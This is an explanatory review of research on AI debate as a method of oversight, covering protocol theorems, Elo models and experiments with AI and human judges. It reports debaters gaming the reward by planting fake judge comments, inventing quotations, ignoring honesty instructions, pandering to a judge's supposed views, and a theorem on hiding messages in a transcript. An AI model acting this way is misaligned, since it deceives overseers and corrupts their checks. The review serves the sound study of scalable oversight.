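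2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice gains points if these new probabilities show that she was right about the old one, and loses points if they show that she was wrong.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
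6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Bob gives the main claim a probability of 90% and Alice says this is too high. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%, Alice gains 0.3 points on average, multiplied by a weight that grows each round. If she had said "too low", she would have lost 0.3.

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim with four subclaims. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 75% is too low. The judge finds that the subclaim is true three times in four, and she gains 0.25. It is false one time in four, and she loses 0.75, so on average she gains nothing. She would have won three debates in four under the older rules, in which Bob had to guess which subclaim to attack.

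Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with only somewhat more computing power can ensure that she gains almost nothing on average by lying. An honest Alice who meets certain conditions can expect at least a fixed minimum score, whatever Bob does. As long as the judgements in the last round were accurate, a developer could therefore use Alice's average score to check whether training had worked, without an answer key.

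The proof has practical limits. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would have to find another way to train him.

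### How much the conclusion depends on each step

An honest Alice can count on her minimum score only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρε. If ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

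| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies say a drug works, and the majority decides | 15 of the 60 being wrong | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies say a drug works, and the majority decides | Any one of the 50 being wrong | 50 |
| A proof has 100 steps, all of them necessary | Any one of the 100 being wrong | 100 |

If each study in the first row has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. In the last row, the conclusion could be certain to be false even though each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, because it could be certain that exactly one step is wrong without anyone knowing which.

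Without stability, a dishonest Bob could deny a true 100-step proof by giving each step a probability of 99%. Each probability would be off by only 0.01, so Alice would gain very little by exposing any one error. Her true argument would fail for the same reason that an obfuscated one does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this failure because their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. An honest Alice may therefore be unable to establish a true answer, although a lying Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. The honest Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, even if many others are unstable.

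The main theorem originally contained an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the mistake, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it. The new definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead of its probability given the other subclaims.

### Checking steps at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues presented a simpler protocol for arguments with the same kind of stability. They showed that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, an existing computer science measure of how easily a few hidden changes to a function's inputs can reverse its output.

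Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. Bob calculates ρ, and if it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance of picking one that the conclusion depends on more. They repeat this for d levels, until they reach a claim that the judge can settle directly.

Suppose Alice falsely says that most of the 90 studies support the drug, and counts 60 in favour. She must have miscounted at least 15 of the 60, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. If she has to defend including that study with another argument of the same kind, and so on for three levels, the chance of catching her is at least 1/4³, or 1/64. An honest Alice never loses, so the overseer can run the debate many times and reject her answer if she loses once. After 300 runs, the chance of catching a lie is over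 99%. Checking everything would take 90³ judgements, or 729,000.

In general, the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1/ρᵈ. Making the chance of missing it negligible takes on the order of ρᵈ log n runs, where n is the length of the question. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false.

In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on each question, meaning it is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions, so a system could satisfy it and still be wrong on most of the few philosophical questions among them. Bob's best strategy in that protocol also depends on Alice's, which makes training harder.

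Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To be right with probability 1 − δ, any such protocol needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ human judgements. For a 100-step proof in which every step is necessary, 90% reliability takes at least 80 judgements. Alice can't avoid this by repeatedly splitting the proof in two. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but a 128-step proof needs seven levels of splits, so ρᵈ is still 2⁷, or 128. For arguments like this, the theorem confirms Barnes and Christiano's suspicion that nobody can reliably find a lone flaw by checking a small part of the argument.

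A better protocol would have to use information about human judgement beyond the answers people give. Mathematicians have stronger methods for checking a computer program when they can read its code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could apply such methods to a person.

A single AI may do as well as two debaters if the argument is robust enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful. They study calculations that use human answers to questions and whose result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of those answers change. One AI performs the calculation, and a person checks a random sample of the answers. If ε is 5%, one version needs on the order of 20 checks, however long the calculation is. Chen and colleagues suggest making a calculation more robust by rephrasing questions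 or taking the majority answer of several people. But their method requires the calculation to be fully specified in advance, and nobody has such a specification for a philosophical argument.

### Knowledge that a debater can't demonstrate

Most debate theory treats the AI as a more powerful reasoner than the judge. Lechner and colleagues argued in November 2026 that the AI's advantage more likely comes from what it has learned. They doubt that any physical computer will solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. When an AI does seem to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes, it has probably learned which cases occur in nature.

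This makes the obfuscation problem worse, because a debater may recognise a bad step but be unable to show the judge what is wrong with it.

Lechner and colleagues therefore model debaters who have to learn what the judge will accept. In each round, the Proposer answers a new question, both debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells them the correct answer. In one example, the Proposer may start with a wrong answer and a weak argument for it. Some reply would defeat the argument, but the Responder's objective counts only the worst case, in which it loses every debate whatever it says. The Responder may therefore make a useless reply in every round. The Proposer then wins, has no incentive to change, and gives the same wrong answer forever.

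This happens in a quarter of runs. Over 1,000 debates, the Proposer averages at least 250 wrong answers but no more than 1.5 losses. A developer who could see only the verdicts would think training had gone almost perfectly.

Penalising the Responder only when it loses a debate it could have won solves the problem in this example, reducing wrong answers to at most 1.5 on average. In another example, opposed debaters can still be wrong half the time under this rule, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Cooperating debaters choose their arguments to learn the judge's standards, and some replies are more informative than others. But the model assumes that both debaters want the right answer. If they didn't, neither would have any reason to expose the other's lies.

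### Conceptual questions

Buhl and colleagues' safety case lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. Every protocol here still ends with a person judging a simple claim. On a conceptual question, there may be no agreed way to check that claim. One example is the claim that a perfect simulation of a brain would feel pain.

Even rare mistakes by the judge can make a liar harder to detect. In the earlier case with a ρ of 4 and three levels, if the judge got a random 1% of the final claims wrong, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 300 runs about 95% of the time. The overseer could then no longer reject an answer after a single loss. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of runs and a liar might lose as few as 2.5%, so the overseer would need roughly a thousand runs to tell them apart.

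More runs don't help against the judge's systematic mistakes. Bob picks at random from subclaims that Alice writes. If she can find false subclaims that the judge believes, she can confine her errors to those, and the judge will approve whichever one Bob picks.

Calculating ρ also requires a rule for combining the subclaims. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a simple rule at the start, such as going with the majority of sound studies on whether a drug works. Philosophers have no such rule for weighing the simplicity of utilitarianism against the intuition that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. If Alice says that three of four considerations support her, Bob can reply that the fourth outweighs the rest. They then disagree about the rule, and the protocol cannot settle that disagreement.

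Even when people agree on a rule, a small change in an intuition may reverse the conclusion. The hospital board's choice between saving 40 lives now and 60 in twenty years depends on whether it discounts future lives by more or less than about 2% a year, and nobody's moral intuitions are that precise. Bob can rightly object that any argument for either option is too sensitive to the discount rate, so Alice would lose whichever she defended. If the research would save 600 lives instead of 60, it would be the better choice at any discount rate below about 14%. That conclusion would hold even if the board's intuitions were far off, so debate would have a much better chance of establishing it.

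Stability therefore varies from one conceptual question to another. Many philosophical arguments are short proofs in which every premise is necessary, so an argument with eight premises has a ρ of 8. A case made up of many separate considerations can have a lower ρ. But a low ρ doesn't help if the same bias underlies all the intuitions Alice cites, because the judge who checks one at random probably shares that bias.

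Even a short philosophical argument can have a flaw that is hard to find. In the eleventh century, Anselm argued in a few sentences that God must exist, because a being that existed only in the mind would not be the greatest conceivable being. Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to feel sure the argument is fallacious than to say exactly where the fallacy is. Philosophers still disagree about which step fails, even though the whole argument is written out.

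Bob also lacks the outside evidence he had about RSA-2048. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, so he could be certain that Alice's argument was wrong before he found the mistake. No comparable test shows that an AI system isn't conscious. If he considers Alice's conclusion unlikely because it seems absurd, he may have sensed a hidden flaw, or he may be unwilling to accept a surprising truth.

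A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post doubted that their analysis applies to most of the bad arguments people care about. The commenter argued that wrong beliefs come in sets, and each one protects the others from objections. An atheist may say that God is too complex to explain the origin of life, but a Christian who holds that God is perfectly simple will reject the premise. Each can point to the exact step where the other goes wrong, so neither has hidden a flaw among thousands of steps, and a judge will tend to agree with whichever shares the judge's assumptions.

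## Whether the more persuasive debater wins regardless of merit

Suppose the hospital board hears a debate and sides with Bob, who wants to keep the money in research. Bob may have won because research is the better choice, because he argues better than Alice, or because the board members already favored research, and the verdict would be the same in each case.

Researchers can remove most of the effect of a debater's skill by having debaters swap sides. It is much harder to tell whether a side won on its merits or because it was easy to make convincing, especially when nobody knows the right answer.

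### Skill, merit and saleability

A debater's skill is its ability to win no matter which side it defends. A side has merit if good arguments support it, and it is saleable to a particular judge if that judge tends to accept it for other reasons. Alice's side may be easier to sell to the board because she can describe patients who are in the wards today, while Bob can only offer statistics about the people he wants to save.

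Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured how persuasive debaters were with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A debater whose rating is d points above its opponent's should win this share of their debates:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal debaters win half each, a lead of 100 points wins 64%, and a lead of 400 points wins 91%.

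We can extend the formula by giving each side points for its merit and for how easy it is to argue convincingly, then adding those points to the rating of the debater who defends it. If merit gives the true side a 100-point lead, it wins 64% of debates between equally rated debaters. If the debater on the false side is rated 200 points higher, the true side is 100 points behind overall and wins only 36%.

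An experimenter can reduce this problem by running the debate again with the sides swapped. The stronger debater now defends the truth with a 300-point lead and wins 85% of the time. Averaged over the two debates, the true side wins about 60% of the time. The last column of the table gives the results if the false side is also 150 points easier to argue persuasively.

| Who defends the true side | True side wins if both sides are equally easy to sell | True side wins if the false side is easier to sell |
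|---|---|---|
| A debater equal to its opponent | 64% | 43% |
| The weaker debater | 36% | 19% |
| The stronger debater | 85% | 70% |
| Average after swapping sides | 60% | 45% |

Swapping sides can't help in the last column, because one answer is easier to sell no matter which debater defends it. Running more debates would make the wrong answer more likely to win overall. If the true side wins 43% of debates between equals, it has only about a 7% chance of winning most of 101 debates, so an overseer who trusted the majority would usually end up confident of the wrong answer.

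Swapping sides also works less well when the debaters are badly matched. With an 800-point gap, the stronger debater wins almost every time, whichever side it argues, so the true side's average win rate falls to 51%. Most experimenters avoid this by having two copies of the same model debate each other.

Even with equal debaters, the results show only one side's total lead over the other. If Bob's side wins 64% of debates, it leads by 100 points. Merit could account for all of that, or Bob's side could be 50 points behind on merit and 150 ahead on saleability. With an answer key, researchers can average over many questions. If true answers are no easier to sell than false ones overall, saleability roughly cancels out, and any remaining lead for the true answers comes from merit. Nobody can do this calculation for questions without an answer key. Expert ratings of the individual arguments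 could provide a separate estimate of merit, but only if saleability doesn't sway the experts too.

### Why better debaters helped judges in 2024

The true side's advantage may also change as debaters improve. Skilled debaters might make better use of good arguments, which would increase the advantage, or they might become so good at defending any position that it disappears. Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not.

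The researchers made 20 debaters of varying strength from four language models. One way to strengthen a debater was to have it write several versions of each speech and keep the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. They swapped the sides and averaged the results because some answers are easier to defend than others. They then gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers.

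Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. With the most persuasive debaters, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they answered without help.

In consultancy, where the judge hears from one AI, more persuasive consultants instead made the judge less accurate, because they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. So the benefit of persuasiveness in debate depended on having an opponent.

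Unlike Khan and colleagues, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained their debaters, using the same kind of reading questions, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They rewarded a small model, Llama 3 8B, for convincing a judge in debates against itself, without telling it which answers were correct. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate.

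After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. A model that Arnesen and colleagues trained as a consultant quoted less and became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech came from its first. The debater's methods also worked on a different judge. Across the stages of training, its win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant. This suggests that the consultant had partly learned one judge's quirks, while the debater had learned something more generally convincing.

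These results depend heavily on the judge being unable to read the story. Under that condition, debating skill is largely the ability to find the right passages, and the correct answer usually has better passages to support it. Khan and colleagues also gave the debaters a quotation tool, which showed the judge whether each quotation really appeared in the story. They warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right.

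The hospital board mainly disagrees about whether a death in twenty years matters as much as a death today. The debaters have no hidden text on this question, and no quotation could settle it. The board members can think about it as directly as the debaters can. A skilled debater might still find a consideration the board had missed, but no tool could verify that it was a good one.

On a question with no verifiable answer, much of debate's value has to come from the debaters' criticism of each other. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that this criticism helped. Judges were 77% accurate after a debate and 75% accurate after reading a case for each answer with no replies. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as two-round debates. The debaters were small models by today's standards, and stronger ones may be better at refutation. But the 2024 experiments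 mostly show that judges benefit from seeing evidence for both answers.

### When training rewards whoever wins

In 2026, two research teams reported on training debaters to solve mathematics problems, with a judge that can see everything relevant but is weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues compared a model they trained as both author and critic with one trained only as an author.

Without a critic, the author learned to put fake comments from the judge or a critic in its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did when it was 60% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

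Adding a critic largely prevented this. The author's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge. The gain was small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability matters more when there is no answer key, because a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

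The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every exchange. Kenton and colleagues report that the author's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50–150 words, but they acknowledge that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

Even with the limit, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems and sometimes wrote in capital letters that it should win. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the author's solution. Some versions of the critic were told to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but they ended up behaving like critics told to attack, because the rewards for winning overrode the instructions.

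Wells and colleagues had a similar result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the author model in that study also became more accurate, but the critic model increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the math problems were too easy for the starting model, which could already solve most of them.

The Elo formula shows how an author could improve while the critic was fooling the judge. Suppose a correct solution is 100 points easier to defend than an incorrect one. Against an equal critic, correct solutions win 64% of the time and incorrect ones 50%. If the critic becomes 400 points stronger, those figures fall to 15% and 9%. Most correct solutions now lose, but they still receive more reward on average than incorrect ones, so training still favours them. If the critic's lead grows to 1,000 points, both kinds win less than 1% of the time and the author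 has almost nothing to learn from. Restricting the critic keeps the contest close enough for merit to affect the reward.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney, and plan to keep only the author's first answer after training. On this view, a manipulative critic does little harm if it leads the author to give better answers, but it does much more harm if a decision-maker such as a hospital board reads the debate itself.

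The same research also showed that a debater can identify the correct answer and still fail to convince a weaker judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

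Methods of persuasion may also carry over to new problems more easily than knowledge does. Models trained with a judge earned similar rewards on familiar and unfamiliar problems, while a model trained on correct answers did noticeably better on the familiar ones. Kenton and colleagues argue that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model trained on mathematics debates could use the same tricks in a debate about the hospital's money without having learned anything about ethics.

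On a conceptual question, the author would also choose which answer to argue for. In the earlier example, merit gave the true side a lead of 100 points. A false answer that was 150 points easier to argue for would be 50 points ahead, so it would earn more reward. The author would learn to give the false answer unless the critic made it harder to argue for. Kenton and colleagues have not tested debate training on questions without clear answers, but they expect that judges would find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones on such questions. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues described debate training as promising but the exploitation of judges as an open problem.

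### Moral debates with no answer key

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates on 145 subjective questions. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

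The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Beforehand, the researchers asked each debater for its own view several times in different words. They started with 300 questions and dropped those on which any debater's answer changed with the wording.

Every model debated every other on each question, with three turns of about 200 words per side. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, each pair argued both sides, so the results measure skill fairly well. o3 won just over 70% of its debates, including 61% of those against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini. If a board heard o3 defend research and Gemini defend treatment, the board would learn very little from a win for research.

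Verdicts depended even more on the side being argued than on which model argued it. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average about 85% of them favoured the same side. That is very roughly equivalent to a 300-point Elo lead, compared with o3's lead of about 200 points over Gemini.

Carro and colleagues think the judge's existing beliefs explain much of this consistency. Merit could also explain it, because some questions have fairly obvious answers, such as whether a courtroom judge should accept a bribe. The researchers kept only the questions on which the models had stable views, which probably removed many of the more finely balanced ones. There is no answer key, so the results can't show how much of the 300 points came from merit.

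#### Arguing for one's own view

All four models had higher ratings when they defended the view they had stated beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, where lying means defending a claim one believes is false.

A simpler possible explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' views, since language models often learn from similar text. A debater arguing for its own view would then often also be arguing for the judge's, and would win more often even if its beliefs had no effect on how well it argued. A better test would use questions on which the debater and the judge disagree, but the researchers didn't measure the judge's beliefs.

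Another model, GPT-5-chat, also compared arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own view. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Debaters nevertheless won more often when defending their own view, with the arguments that GPT-5-chat rated lower. This fits the idea that the appeal of the position influenced the judge more than the quality of the arguments did. But GPT-5-chat may have its own biases, such as a bias towards elaborate writing, and clarity and relevance aren't the same as merit.

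#### Choosing the side the judge prefers

In another part of the experiment, debaters chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote each description to conflict with the debater's own view. If a debater had put duty above revenge, for example, they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge supposedly preferred, and rarely switched when they had no description. The descriptions were fictional, and the actual judge had instructions to be objective.

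In the original debate proposal, debaters choose their own answers so that neither has to lie. But this gives a debater that wants to win a reason to choose the answer the judge is most likely to accept. If the judge is a hospital board and both debaters know it likes research, both may recommend research, and the board will hear only the view it already held. Assigning sides would ensure that the board heard the other case, although the side it already preferred would still have an advantage.

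#### Speaking second

Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the debaters took turns. Every model spoke second in some debates, and the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. The second speaker can reply to an argument in the same round, and nobody can answer its final speech.

Kovařík and Carey derived that a strong effect of speaking order is a warning sign. An overseer can hold the debate in both orders and distrust the verdict if it changes.

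### Rhetoric that shifts human judges

Human judges can also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories they hadn't read. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. The researchers' choice of suspect made the false side fairly easy to argue convincingly.

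They produced one ordinary debate for each of four stories and then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular bias:

- **Anchoring:** the debater made its preferred interpretation prominent early on, because people tend to stick close to what they hear first.
- **Verbosity:** the debater gave a longer case, because people may mistake length for quality.
- **Fallacies:** the debater used faulty reasoning that people often overlook, such as offering a false choice between two options.
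- **Jargon:** the debater used technical language to sound like an expert.

The other side's speeches stayed the same. The researchers applied each technique to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others, so they could separate its effect from the effect of being right. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates, and each participant judged one.

The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment doesn't establish which of them worked.

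For a judge who would otherwise be evenly divided, 8.6 percentage points equals about 60 Elo points. If the true side had a lead of 100 points, an opponent using these techniques would reduce it to 40, and the true side would win 56% of debates instead of 64%. This effect is modest, but a debater in training could discover much more effective techniques than the four the researchers chose.

The size of the effect depends partly on how Liu and colleagues selected the debates. They tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed the other way. Because the rhetoric they kept had already worked on an AI, the result is a poor estimate of the effect in ordinary debates. However, training debaters would select rhetoric in a similar way, by rewarding whatever convinced the judge.

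Only one side used the techniques in each debate. If Alice and Bob used them equally well, the effects might cancel out, just as skill does between copies of the same model. But the effects would not cancel out if a technique suited one side better. For example, a false choice between two options helps someone defending a simple answer more than someone arguing that the question is complicated.

Participants who correctly identified the side using a manipulative technique chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Teaching judges to spot manipulation might therefore help. But participants were asked about manipulation after giving their verdict, so some may have noticed it only because they had already rejected that side.

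Speaking order appeared to matter more than rhetoric. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, whereas Carro and colleagues found an advantage for speaking second. However, Liu and colleagues kept the same speaking order in every version of a story, so the two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier.

Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A judge of a detective story can set aside the rhetoric and consider evidence such as a footprint or a missing key. The hospital board can also turn to evidence when the debaters disagree about survival rates, but not when they disagree about how much future lives matter.

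### Misleading a judge with true statements

A debater may be able to influence a judge without saying anything false or winning a debate it should have lost. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was the cause. The verdict is correct and every statement is true, but the judge also forms a belief about the cause, which nobody debated.

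Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. One debater, Alice, defends the result of a long calculation by stating, at each step, the probability of a particular outcome. Her opponent, Bob, can challenge any probability that is too far from the truth, and the judge then checks it. The rules have to tolerate small errors because both debaters estimate the probabilities from samples. Alice can use this tolerance to send a message, making all her probabilities slightly too high to mean one thing or slightly too low to mean another.

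A single figure reveals almost nothing, but the message becomes clearer as the debate goes on. Similarly, if a coin lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time, one toss is nearly useless for telling which, but a guess based on the majority of 10,000 tosses will be right about 98% of the time. Holland and colleagues prove that the amount Alice reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until she has revealed the whole message, where Δ is the size of her shift and T is the number of steps. If Δ is small enough, her chance of winning hardly changes.

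One proposed partial remedy is to let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. Honest errors tend to cancel out in the average but a steady shift in one direction remains, so Bob can detect a shift about √W times smaller than before, or ten times smaller if W is 100. This requires the judge to do more checking. The proof covers only a steady shift, so Alice might be able to hide a message in some other pattern.

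The result is a theorem about how much information a transcript can carry. Holland and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the message or be misled by it. But debaters using ordinary language have far more freedom than Alice has in the model, because they choose which facts to mention, in what order and in what words.

An opponent provides some protection against selective evidence. If Alice mentions only the research projects that failed, Bob can describe the ones that succeeded, and he has good reason to, because her selection could make him lose the debate. But if all the failures she mentions happened under the current head of research, the board may start to doubt that person's competence, although the debate is about how to spend the money. If those doubts won't affect the verdict, Bob gains nothing by using his limited words to correct them.

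Slanted framing is also harder to correct when the question is moral. If the board must choose between treatment that would save 40 people now and research that would save 60 in twenty years, Alice can truthfully say that choosing research lets 40 patients die, and Bob that choosing treatment lets 60 people die later. Each can answer the other's framing with the opposite one, but Alice's will have more effect if the board reacts more strongly to deaths it can picture. The board can't tell whether that reaction is a bias unless it knows how much future lives matter.

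## What debates with known answers show about judges

When experimenters know the right answer, they can tell whether a debate corrected a judge's mistake or caused one. The results differ sharply between judges. People have become more accurate after reading debates that did not help most AI judges and made a few less accurate.

### Whether debate beats no help at all

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had strong language models debate in front of weaker ones acting as judges. In some tasks, only the debaters could read the passage containing the answer, while in others the judge saw everything they saw. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single consultant defend an assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate reliably helped only in the tasks with a hidden passage, and results in the others were mixed.

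Debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge, because a consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time can make a judge less accurate than they would be with no help. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone, 60% after a consultancy and 68% after a debate. Debate then beats consultancy by eight points, but the judge is still two points less accurate than when working alone.

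The gap in ability between debaters and judge also seems to matter. Carro and colleagues point out that in the 2024 tasks without hidden information, debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Presumably a much weaker judge can't follow the arguments, and an equally able one has little to learn from them.

The hospital board's question includes both kinds. Alice may know survival figures that the board has never seen, but the debaters have no hidden information about how much future lives matter, so the mixed results are the better guide for that part of the question.

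### Judges who already have a view

The judges in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment had no strong opinion about the stories they were judging. The researchers warned that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, or with judges who had already made up their minds.

Rahman and colleagues tested the second possibility in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The participants judged 121 factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim in half of the 896 sessions, and one copy argued for an assigned answer in the other half. The AIs could cite reference sources.

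| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points in accuracy from debate. Mainstream judges scored 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but about half of that gap came from consultancy lowering their accuracy. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% kept it. For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

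The two groups started with almost the same accuracy, so their general views about the pandemic had little effect on whether they judged a particular claim correctly. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, which people could get right or wrong whether or not they trusted masks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether people with different outlooks can learn details from a debate than about whether a debate can overturn an outlook.

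Judges' confidence in their initial answer made more difference than their outlook. After a debate, 62% of judges who began with little confidence in a wrong answer switched to the right one, compared with 33% of those who began more than 70% confident in a wrong answer. A committed utilitarian judging a debate about utilitarianism is probably more like the confident group, and debaters have no journal article to cite that would settle the question.

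Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges, and used only AI judges for a set of claims about climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such a profile. This benefit may not extend to ethics, because a profile that includes moral beliefs might determine the judge's answer to a moral question before the debate began.

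### Why people gained more than AI judges

Carro and colleagues designed their questions so that a mistaken general belief would lead to a mistaken specific answer. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably think that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. The correct answer is that the policy restricted an existing market. They wrote 100 such questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate them.

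The human experiments involved 507 people, each in a single session. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Because the debate group started ten points lower, the two groups finished only about nine points apart. Part of the debate group's rise may have occurred because its starting score was low by chance.

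Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Someone who had read about American policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group's accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the margin of error around the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no benefit. Such carry-over would be valuable in ethics, where a principle the hospital board accepts about research funding also bears on vaccination and screening.

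Judges' confidence after the debate was a useful guide to their accuracy. Across the debate and group-discussion sessions, 61.3% of people's verdicts were right. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but these made up only just over a quarter of the total. An overseer could apply the same filter to conceptual questions, but could not check whether confident judges were more often right or just more stubborn.

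The AI judges started out much more accurate. The table gives the accuracy of several of them when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. These models' training data probably included most of the relevant facts, so the debaters could add little new information.

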